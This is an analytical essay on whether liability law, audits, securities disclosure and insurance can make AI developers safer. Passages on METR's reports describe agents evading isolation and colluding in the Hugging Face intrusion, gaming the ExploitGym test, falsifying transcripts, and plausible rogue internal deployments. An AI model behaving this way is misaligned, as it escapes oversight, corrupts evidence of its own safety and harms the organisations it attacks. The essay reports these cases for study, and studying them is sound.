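Courts have begun to let some cases against AI developers proceed. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. The court allowed her product liability claim to go ahead because the app could count as a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement costs a developer money but sets no precedent for later cases. In August 2025, the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his death.

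Cases about agents are even less certain. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. The developer and the user both shape what a model does, so each can blame the other.

California has come closest to a law on developers' liability for catastrophes. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and the state could have sued those that failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers, those with revenues of more than $500 million a year, to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines for breaking these rules. The maximum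 is $1 million per violation, however great the harm, and none of the money compensates victims. Fines of this size add little to a large developer's expected costs.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded its return in October 2026, and the centre-right replied that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI, which would apply to cases like the Hugging Face intrusion.

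Despite the withdrawal, Europeans have a remedy under a separate directive on defective products. Adopted in 2024, it extends no-fault liability to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries to people and damage to their private property and data, so it would not help the software company with its $5 million loss.

The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new rules. Eastland reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. In October 2026 the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy the harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to. Legal experts, however, doubt whether existing law is strong enough.

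Several proposals in Congress would strengthen it:

- **The AI LEAD Act** would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or on a strict liability basis, according to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. It would also ban terms in which users waive their rights, which might affect liability caps. The law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that strict liability would apply even to a developer that had used "all possible care", unless someone had substantially modified the system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* adds that the law would apply to new lawsuits over old harm, so developers could owe money for models they have already released.
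- **A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy** would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan released in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

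Other drafts would create a general duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes one that would also override state AI laws. Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. By contrast, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) finds that this draft may leave states substantial room for their own consumer protection laws. A federal duty that displaced stronger state claims could leave victims worse off.

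A duty also does more for victims if they can enforce it themselves. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, would enforce its audit and incident-reporting rules with civil penalties and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Such penalties may deter a developer, but they don't compensate anyone it has harmed.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. More proposals are likely: EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing bills that cover company liability. Some developers may not resist, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

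Premise 1 currently holds only in part. Deployers bear most of the ordinary losses that AI causes them, and some of that cost reaches developers through prices. Developers bear the cost of harm to third parties only if courts extend existing law to AI, and insurers have to guess whether courts will.

### What better liability law would still miss

In *The limits of liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but he lists several harms it cannot reach. If people use AI to spread false stories before an election, no particular victim is likely to have a claim. If a developer publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leaders then cut corners to stay ahead, no court will trace a later accident back to the publication. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials care more about political consequences than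 financial ones.

Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable for harming people elsewhere, but a court can do little to a company with no substantial assets in its territory. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. He also proposes punitive damages after near misses, to address harms that would be too large for any developer to pay for.

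Liability can also make firms secretive, because a company's own test results may become evidence against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes offering firms immunity in return for audits and disclosure, so that being open carries less legal risk.

Weil's first objection is that even when the law makes every developer pay for all the harm it causes, developers can still have too little reason to fund safety research. A new safety technique is what economists call a *public good*, because one developer's use of it leaves no less for the others and it is hard to stop them from copying it. Suppose a flaw costs each of five developers $3 million in damages, and a $10 million research project would show all of them how to remove it. Together they would save $15 million, but a developer that funded the project by itself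 would spend $10 million to save $3 million, so none of them does it.

Liability does make the research easier to fund, because the five developers have $15 million to gain if they can agree on who pays. Without liability, they would save nothing by removing the flaw and would have no financial reason to share the cost. Weil suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy to cover the remaining shortfall in funding. Tsoy suggests that a government subsidy to the developer might solve the problem when deployers won't jointly pay for safer models. The government could recover part of the subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit.

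An insurer might also pay for the research. If one company covered all five developers, spending $10 million on the research would save it $15 million in claims. The spending would be worthwhile if the insurer could keep enough of the saving before competition forced its premiums down. A mutual insurer owned by the developers, as Trout proposes, would avoid this problem because its owners would receive the savings whether it kept them or lowered premiums.

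## Whether outsiders can tell a safer system from a less safe one

An insurer can charge developers according to their risk only if it knows which of them are riskier. The classic reason to doubt the second premise, that outsiders can tell, comes from the market for used cars.

In 1970 George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know which used cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave the market, which lowers the average quality and then the price. In the worst case, this can continue until only lemons remain.

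The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose that two kinds of supplier sell agents that look alike:

| Supplier | Cost of supplying the agent | Value to a buyer who knew which kind it was |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Careless | $40,000 | $50,000 |

If half the agents come from careful suppliers, a buyer who can't tell which ones will pay at most $75,000. A careful supplier would lose $5,000 on every sale at that price, so it stops selling. Buyers realise that only careless suppliers are left and offer at most $50,000.

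Careful suppliers can stay in business if they make up more than 60 per cent of the market, but each has an incentive to drop its precautions. At 70 per cent, buyers pay up to $85,000. At that price, a careful supplier makes $5,000 a sale and could make $45,000, as careless suppliers do, by dropping its precautions. Experience helps buyers notice this if the agent makes mistakes every week, but not if the danger is a disaster that may never happen.

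A certificate can restore the price difference between careful and careless agents. Suppose a test costs $10,000 and no careless agent can pass it. Certified agents then sell for up to $100,000, and a careful supplier makes a profit of $10,000 on each. But if half the careless agents pass, careless suppliers will apply too. A third of certified agents will then be careless, so buyers will pay only about $83,000. The careful supplier, whose costs are $90,000 including the test, will leave the market again. So a mediocre test can fail to keep careful suppliers in the market even though it gives buyers some information.

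The test doesn't have to be perfect, however. A pass adds $50,000 to the price of a careless agent and the test costs $10,000, so applying loses money on average if the chance of passing is below one in five. A test that catches more than 80 per cent of careless agents would therefore deter their suppliers, provided they get only one attempt. If repeat tests are cheap, and a supplier can go to three auditors who miss different things and show buyers only the pass, tests that each catch 80 per cent of careless agents would together stop only about half of them.

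### What firms would disclose

Tomei and colleagues want AI firms to publish the same facts in the same form, so that insurers, customers and investors can compare the firms. Every quarter, a developer would report how much computing power it had used for safety work, for each stage of training and for running its models. It would describe how it intends its models to behave and how it trains them to do so. It would also report its incidents and the results of its adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These results would include how many tests it ran, how often it ran them and what risks they revealed.

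Some of these facts would be more useful to a buyer than others. Spending on safety doesn't show how safe a system is, and a developer can raise the figure by relabelling ordinary work as safety work. Adversarial test results depend on who chose the attacks. Incident counts come closest to measuring safety itself, but a developer that searches hard for incidents will find more of them and may look worse than one that barely searches. To compare the counts, buyers would need to know how hard each developer had looked.

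Tomei and colleagues recognise the danger of *safety-washing*, or presenting a product or firm as safer than the evidence supports. They compare it to the greenwashing that followed when investment funds adopted environmental and social goals without consistent measures. They also cite a list of 43 questionable research practices that can inflate an AI system's benchmark results without amounting to outright misconduct. But their examples of successful standardisation, the benchmarks GPQA, MMLU and MATH, measure knowledge and reasoning, and a dangerous model could score highest on all three. The industry has standardised measures of capability much more easily than measures of safety.

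Disclosure can also give away trade secrets. Tomei and colleagues think the drug industry has found a workable balance, because companies such as Merck and Roche publish their trial methods and the uncertainties in their research while patents still protect their products. This would work less well for AI developers, who keep many of their training methods secret, because rivals could use those methods once they were disclosed. Detailed reports of successful attacks could also help attackers.

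An auditor can partly overcome this by examining the secrets in confidence and publishing only a conclusion. Buyers then have to judge the auditor instead of the model, which may be easier but creates other problems.

### Using securities filings

The United States already requires publicly traded companies to disclose risks. They file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a short notice, the 8-K, usually within four business days of an important event. Since 2023 they have had to report serious cyberattacks this way. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same treatment for AI.

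Under their plan, the SEC would explain which AI risks and incidents companies have to disclose. It would add AI incidents to the 8-K, and a section on AI risks and how the company manages them to the 10-K. It would prosecute companies that mislead investors about AI. Large private companies would lose some of the exemptions that let them avoid filing. A shorter essay, *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025), lists examples of incidents that should trigger a notice, including systemic model failures, major outages, the loss of access to an essential outside model, and significant changes to safety guardrails.

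Current filings contain little of this. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 notices about AI that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025, and found that almost all the notices concerned commercial ventures such as licensing deals. Annual reports are somewhat better, since 56 per cent of the Fortune 500 listed AI as a risk in 2024. But Strauss and colleagues, drawing on an academic study of such reports, complain that even companies that discuss specific AI risks, such as Netflix and Salesforce, use boilerplate.

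The 2023 rule on cyberattacks gives some reason for optimism. Strauss and colleagues report that companies now disclose attacks faster and in a more comparable form, and seem to devote more resources to the problem. They credit both the rule and strong enforcement.

The plan may not require the companies that matter most to file. The 2012 JOBS Act raised from 500 to 2,000 the number of shareholders at which a private company must start reporting, and an investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025. Congress could close this gap by changing the law.

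The other gap is harder to close, because it comes from the purpose of the filings. A company has to disclose what is *material*, which in US law means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If an event is uncertain, courts weigh how likely it is against how large it would be. Suppose a company worth $500 billion sells an agent that does $50 million of harm to people who can't trace it. Paying for all of it would cost the company 0.01 per cent of its value. It will probably pay nothing, so a reasonable investor has little reason to care. The filings would therefore leave out much the same harms that liability misses.

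Strauss and O'Reilly accept that disclosure won't fix every AI risk. They also argue that of the two popular accounts of AI risk, runaway superintelligence and ordinary commercial pressure, only the second belongs in corporate filings. The Hugging Face intrusion, less than nine months later, doesn't fit neatly into either. Rogue agents caused it, but it also exposed a commercial developer to lawsuits and lost trust, which investors care about. A materiality test could cover such an incident, as long as the victim discovers it and can complain.

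The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted in December 2025 to recommend guidance on AI disclosure because of a "lack of consistency" in what companies report (Crowell & Moring, *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) described the SEC as unlikely to follow the advice. In May 2026 the agency proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly (*SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). Strauss and O'Reilly had argued that companies should have to give more notice of specific events if quarterly reports were dropped.

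### What the Zoom case shows

Tomei and colleagues use Zoom as their example of a successful audit. Zoom hired two security firms in 2020 and then introduced end-to-end encryption, which gives only the people on a call the keys to decrypt it. But the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Zoom had been advertising end-to-end encryption since at least 2016 without providing it.

The Zoom case is therefore better evidence of the lemons problem than of a solution to it. For about four years, customers could not tell Zoom's encryption from true end-to-end encryption, and Zoom had no need to pay for the latter. Customers demanded proof only after outside researchers and journalists had exposed the weakness. Encryption is also relatively easy to check, since an expert can establish who holds the keys.

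The audits may well have helped Zoom fix its security quickly, but by then it had strong reasons to want a thorough audit. A company with a good reputation and a hidden flaw has much less reason to want one. The FTC's settlement also required Zoom to have an independent assessor review its security every two years, and gave the FTC authority to approve the assessor. This addresses a weakness of ordinary audits, in which the company usually chooses and pays its own examiner.

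### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on this weakness comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, although an auditing firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

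Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, had to accept new terms:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant could not replace it.
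- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common fund, enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

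The remaining plants carried on as before. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

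The new terms cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly where the new terms applied, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Some cheating continued even under the new terms, with 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

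Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This result is less solid than the one about honesty, because it depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The worst polluters risked the most from an honest audit, because the regulator tended to tolerate small violations and save its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

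Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't separate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped by itself. But every auditor in the new scheme got it at the same time, so something else could have changed then and caused the jump.

The trial is a strong warning about AI certificates that developers and deployers buy from auditors of their choice. It is weaker support for the idea that a market will fix the problem, because in Gujarat a court had made audits compulsory and a public regulator punished the polluters. Without a regulator, somebody else has to choose the auditor, pay for the work and act on the result. A large customer or an insurer could do all three, and the insurer would lose money if the auditor were too lenient. The state could also license auditors.

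Credit ratings show a similar pattern in a richer and more sophisticated industry. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The staff who monitored the bundles judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded staff who rated them, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Neither study was a randomised trial, but both fit the Gujarat result. The drawback of charging investors instead is that ratings are easy to pass on, and people who can get them free won't pay.

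Even an independent payer can end up rewarding superficial audits. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market in which thorough AI audits cost more than superficial ones and the government, which funds the auditors, can't tell which it is getting. If it pays both the same, the superficial auditors make more money, so the lemons problem reappears among the auditors.

In the model, paying auditors for each violation they find doesn't reward thoroughness, because AI companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how careful to be. They behave well with a thorough auditor, who then finds no violations and earns nothing. Bova recommends paying auditors every time, unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. If the fee is $3 million and a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a superficial one, superficial audits stop being worthwhile once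 the payer discovers more than a third of their failures. Back-checks like those in Gujarat are one way to discover these failures.

### What AI evaluators can see

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment for its assessments. However, its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that it accepts free access and computing credits from developers. METR also depends on developers being willing to give it access.

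Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw notes the models write as they reason, and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reaches a conclusion that no customer or investor could have reached alone: AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

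The companies had no right to veto the report, but each could remove its own confidential information, and any of them could have dropped out partway through without the public knowing. METR also "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies" and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not think central. METR is open about all this and explains that it needs good working relationships with the companies. But buyers need comparisons between companies to choose the safer supplier. They can learn about the average developer from an industry-wide report, but in Akerlof's market buyers already know the average.

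In July and August 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

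OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. It also set important limits:

| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July, although agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why |
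| Left out | How well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free computing credits |

An insurer or a large customer would care most about the questions left out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on the same day as the 91-page independent one. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

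The investigators also faced a problem of independence that Gujarat's auditors did not. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that same model. METR found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out, and noticed that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. Evaluators could avoid having a model examine copies of itself by using one from a different developer, though that model may be unreliable too.

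### How far test results predict behaviour in use

The intrusion began during a test, and it shows how little a test score can mean. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a known software flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks worked out how the test generated the strings. They could have submitted the strings for a perfect score, because OpenAI was not checking how they had got them.

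The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small and easy to spot. ExploitGym measures hacking skill, but a safety test that relies on automatic scores and logs could fail in the same way. An AI system can falsify the evidence used to test it, unlike the smoke that the Gujarat back-checkers measured.

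The system tested can also differ from the one customers buy. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests without the filters that block hacking requests in the public version. METR thinks the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, so the tests may have made the model look more dangerous than the public version is. Buyers can't tell how much a result applies to them unless the certifier specifies which version it tested, with which safeguards and tools.

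AIUC-1, the certificate behind ElevenLabs' insurance, has an advantage here because it covers the agents that customers will use rather than a bare model. If an agent passed all 5,835 tests that ElevenLabs' agents took, and the tests were a random sample of real calls, its failure rate would probably be below about 1 in 1,900. A client with a million calls a year could still see around 500 failures. If the tests were divided evenly among the 14 risk categories, each category would have about 417, which would show only that failures of that kind probably happen less than once in 140 attempts.

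Testers deliberately make many of the calls difficult rather than sampling them at random, so an agent may do better in ordinary use than in the test. It may do worse against a determined attacker, who can keep trying until something works and then repeat it. A developer might also update the underlying model the week after the agent passes. AIUC-1 is therefore more informative about common mistakes under normal conditions than about new attacks or what an agent might do with more power than it had in the test.

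Records of incidents in real use would help show which tests are reliable. METR wants AI companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the records showed that agents with good test results caused fewer incidents, insurers and customers would have a reason to pay for good results.

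Such records would work best for failures that happen often. For catastrophes, a clean record is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose one developer runs a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and another runs a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten years, the first has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the second about 99 per cent. The first developer is ten times as dangerous, but a buyer who compares their histories would most likely see no difference.

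## Whether insurers reduce AI risk or only price and avoid it

A reliable test makes AI agents safer only if somebody acts on the results. Premise 3 is that insurers will act on them, and so reduce risk as well as price it. But an insurer can instead protect itself by charging every customer enough to cover the losses of careless ones, or by refusing to cover AI at all.

### An insurer's tools

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as regulators in a 2012 article that Trout draws on. They say an insurer is like a regulator because it has to work out which safety measures are worth having, and like a court because it has to verify harm and decide who caused it.

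An insurer can tie each customer's premium to its risk, so that safer firms pay less. It can require precautions and turn away firms that won't take them. After selling a policy, it can monitor the customer, as motor insurers do with devices that record how people drive. And it can refuse a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms.

Monitoring matters more for AI than for most risks because AI agents change quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.), whose authors include insurers, brokers and AI researchers, estimates that the length of tasks an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. An insurer that checks a customer only at the yearly renewal could find the customer's agents doing tasks eight times as long as a year earlier.

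Suppose a company's AI agent makes payments, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that it causes a loss of $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Paying someone to check large transfers would cost $40,000 a year and halve the chance of a loss. That would cut the expected loss by $50,000 a year, which is more than the check costs, so it is worth having.

An insurer that adds 30 per cent to the expected loss, to cover its expenses and profit, would charge $130,000 without the check and $65,000 with it. The check costs $40,000, so the company pays for it and comes out $25,000 ahead. But if the insurer can't tell whether anyone checks the transfers, it might offer only 10 per cent off. The check would then save the company only $13,000 in premium, so the company wouldn't pay for it.

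Now suppose the insurer charges 0.13 per cent of revenue, and the company's revenue is $100 million. The premium is $130,000 whether or not the company pays for the $40,000 check. The insurer would cover any loss, so the company gains nothing from the check. Without insurance, the company would have paid for the check because it would have borne the loss itself. Insurance priced on revenue alone has therefore made the company less careful, an effect known as moral hazard.

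More generally, a precaution pays for itself if

D + (p₀ − p₁) × U > C

D is the discount, C is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a loss without it and with it, and U is the part of the loss the company would still bear. With a $500,000 deductible, U is $500,000 and the check saves the company another $5,000 a year, so the discount has to exceed only $35,000.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote the main sceptical reply to Ben-Shahar and Logue in 2022, argue that a deductible is not one of an insurer's tools, because it is a part of the loss that nobody has insured. Trout thinks they have a point but replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on behaviour. In the example, however, the deductible has only a small effect.

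An insurer can make the check a condition of cover without offering any discount. The company then has to choose between paying $40,000 and losing its policy. This works if the company needs the policy and no rival insurer will sell it one without the condition.

The formula also helps to judge Tomei and colleagues' example of American commercial property, where owners replaced their roofs as premiums rose. A general rise in premiums gives owners no reason to replace a roof, because they pay it either way. A new roof pays off only if the insurer charges less for a building with one or refuses to cover a building without one. Property insurers can do this because inspectors can examine a roof and insurers know how storms damage old ones.

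The roof example is good evidence that insurers can change behaviour when a precaution is visible and its value is known. It is weaker evidence of how much they change it, since owners also replace worn-out roofs. No insurer yet knows an AI agent's weak points as well as it knows roofs.

The same reasoning applies to the company that supplies an agent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) writes the expected damage as p(s)E[L], where p(s) is the chance of an accident when the supplier spends s on safety, and E[L] is the average loss per accident. If an insurer pays every claim and nobody holds the supplier to account, the supplier can ignore p(s)E[L] and spend as little as possible on safety. Users may also give a fully insured agent more dangerous work. The paper's remedies include leaving part of each loss with the policyholder and making cover depend on disclosure and monitoring.

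### Where Trout and the sceptics disagree

Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, accepts that insurance causes moral hazard, but argues that insurers can more than make up for it when firms are already taking too little care, as he thinks AI developers are. He expects insurers to try to reduce losses for commercial reasons, and to fund safety research that helps all their customers, as motor insurers have done with headlights.

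Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect AI insurers to stay solvent without making anyone safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), they point out that companies hide most AI failures, so insurers learn mainly about the few that end in court or do visible damage. Trout replies that every new risk starts without data, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply. He thinks the better objection is that AI changes so fast that last year's losses may be of little use in predicting next year's.

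Cheap testing helps only if insurers do it. Schwarcz and Wolff predict in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that they mostly won't, because few have the technical staff and because brokers and clients will press them to keep assessments light. Cyber insurers have relied on long questionnaires for these reasons. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. A customer insuring an AI agent could also truthfully answer that a person reviews the agent's work, even if that person approves everything without reading it.

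Insurers also have to know which precautions work. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers often can't learn this even from their own claims, because the files don't include which defences the victim had. The insurers' lawyers sometimes prefer to leave this information out, since a written record could help someone sue the victim.

This is the most damaging of their objections, because insurers who suppress the evidence can't learn from it. Trout agrees that insurers suppress evidence, and adds that some of these lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. An insurer pays for its customers' legal liability, which can differ from the harm they cause. Suppose it has $50,000 to spend on a customer, and could buy either testing that prevents $80,000 of expected claims or legal work that defeats $120,000 of them. It will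 choose the legal work, and there will be as many accidents as before.

Trout proposes changing the law. Under a no-fault rule, claimants would not have to prove negligence, so the same legal work might defeat only $30,000 of claims, and the insurer would pay for the testing instead. Disclosure rules also make it harder to hide evidence. This is a reasonable answer, but it means premise 3, like premise 1, depends on liability law.

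Trout's fallback argument, that even a crude premium restrains risky activity, depends on how the premium is calculated. If it is a percentage of revenue, a company can run ten times as many agents without paying more, as long as its sales stay the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore recommends that insurers track how much customers use AI. But a premium based on use would discourage careful expansion as much as reckless expansion.

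### What cyber insurance achieved

The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that American officials have already tried to use insurance to improve security, in the case of cyber risk. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, officials and companies believed that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts for using them and update their terms every year, much faster than a regulator could. Advocates of AI insurance now make almost the same argument.

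The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers kept setting premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which CSIS notes may have helped finance the attackers. After waiting ten years for insurers to collect data on cyberattacks, the United States government passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report them.

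The record since then is better. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on certain defences to require, including multi-factor authentication. Several large insurers began to pool their claims data in 2021. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many insurers require such controls, but doubt that insurers know which controls matter most or whether customers maintain them.

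Insurers could have demanded multi-factor authentication much earlier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes the delay to competition, because when insurers are competing hard for customers, one that insists on precautions loses business to one that doesn't. Agreed minimum standards might have given underwriters the leverage to spread the practice before the ransomware surge and made the surge less severe. Insurers instead learned from heavy losses, which is a poor way to learn about AI because its worst accidents could be much larger.

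Cyber insurers also have less incentive to prevent losses because they cover only part of them. A business's cyber insurance covers about 28 per cent of the losses from an average breach, so an insurer that spends $1 on prevention has to prevent about $3.60 of losses to break even. Across the economy, insurance covers between 1 and 10 per cent of cyber losses.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff's essays explain how insurers set prices and investigate attacks, but they don't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but this shows only that insurers charge enough in total, not that their customers are safer. The ransomware surge, as well as insurers' demands, gave companies a reason to adopt multi-factor authentication after 2020. Still, the sceptics have the stronger argument about the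 first twenty years, because insurers can't reward good security through premiums that don't depend on it.

### Factories, operating theatres, cars and fuel tanks

Trout's main example of success is workers' compensation. In the 1910s American law made employers clearly liable for injuries at work, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But clearer liability, compulsory insurance and better machinery all contributed, and the figures can't separate their effects. The period Trout cites also starts more than a decade after the law changed. The example is better evidence for the combination of these measures, including a strong liability rule, than for insurers alone.

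Trout hopes that AI insurers will share data, learn which precautions work and give customers discounts for adopting them, as happened in American anaesthesia. Anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong, and insurers then cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for those who adopted the resulting recommendations. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Equipment and training also improved in those years, so nobody can say how much the discounts contributed.

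Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 90 per cent over the twentieth century, and Trout partly credits insurers for the decline, citing their crash tests and their campaign for compulsory airbags. But the insurers' crash-testing institute dates only from 1959, so it can't explain the decline before then. Rollover crashes provide more persuasive evidence. The risk of death or serious injury when a car rolls over was 27 per cent lower in models from 2010–2016 than in models from 1995–1999, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes much of the improvement to carmakers' efforts to score better in the institute's ratings. Insurers paid for the testing, but it improved safety through carmakers' competition for buyers.

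A few studies come closer to isolating insurers' effect on risk. Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, which alone would make monitoring look effective, but the volunteers also became 30 per cent safer once monitoring began. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that car insurance makes people drive less carefully. The two results are compatible, because insurance can make drivers careless and monitoring can partly reverse that.

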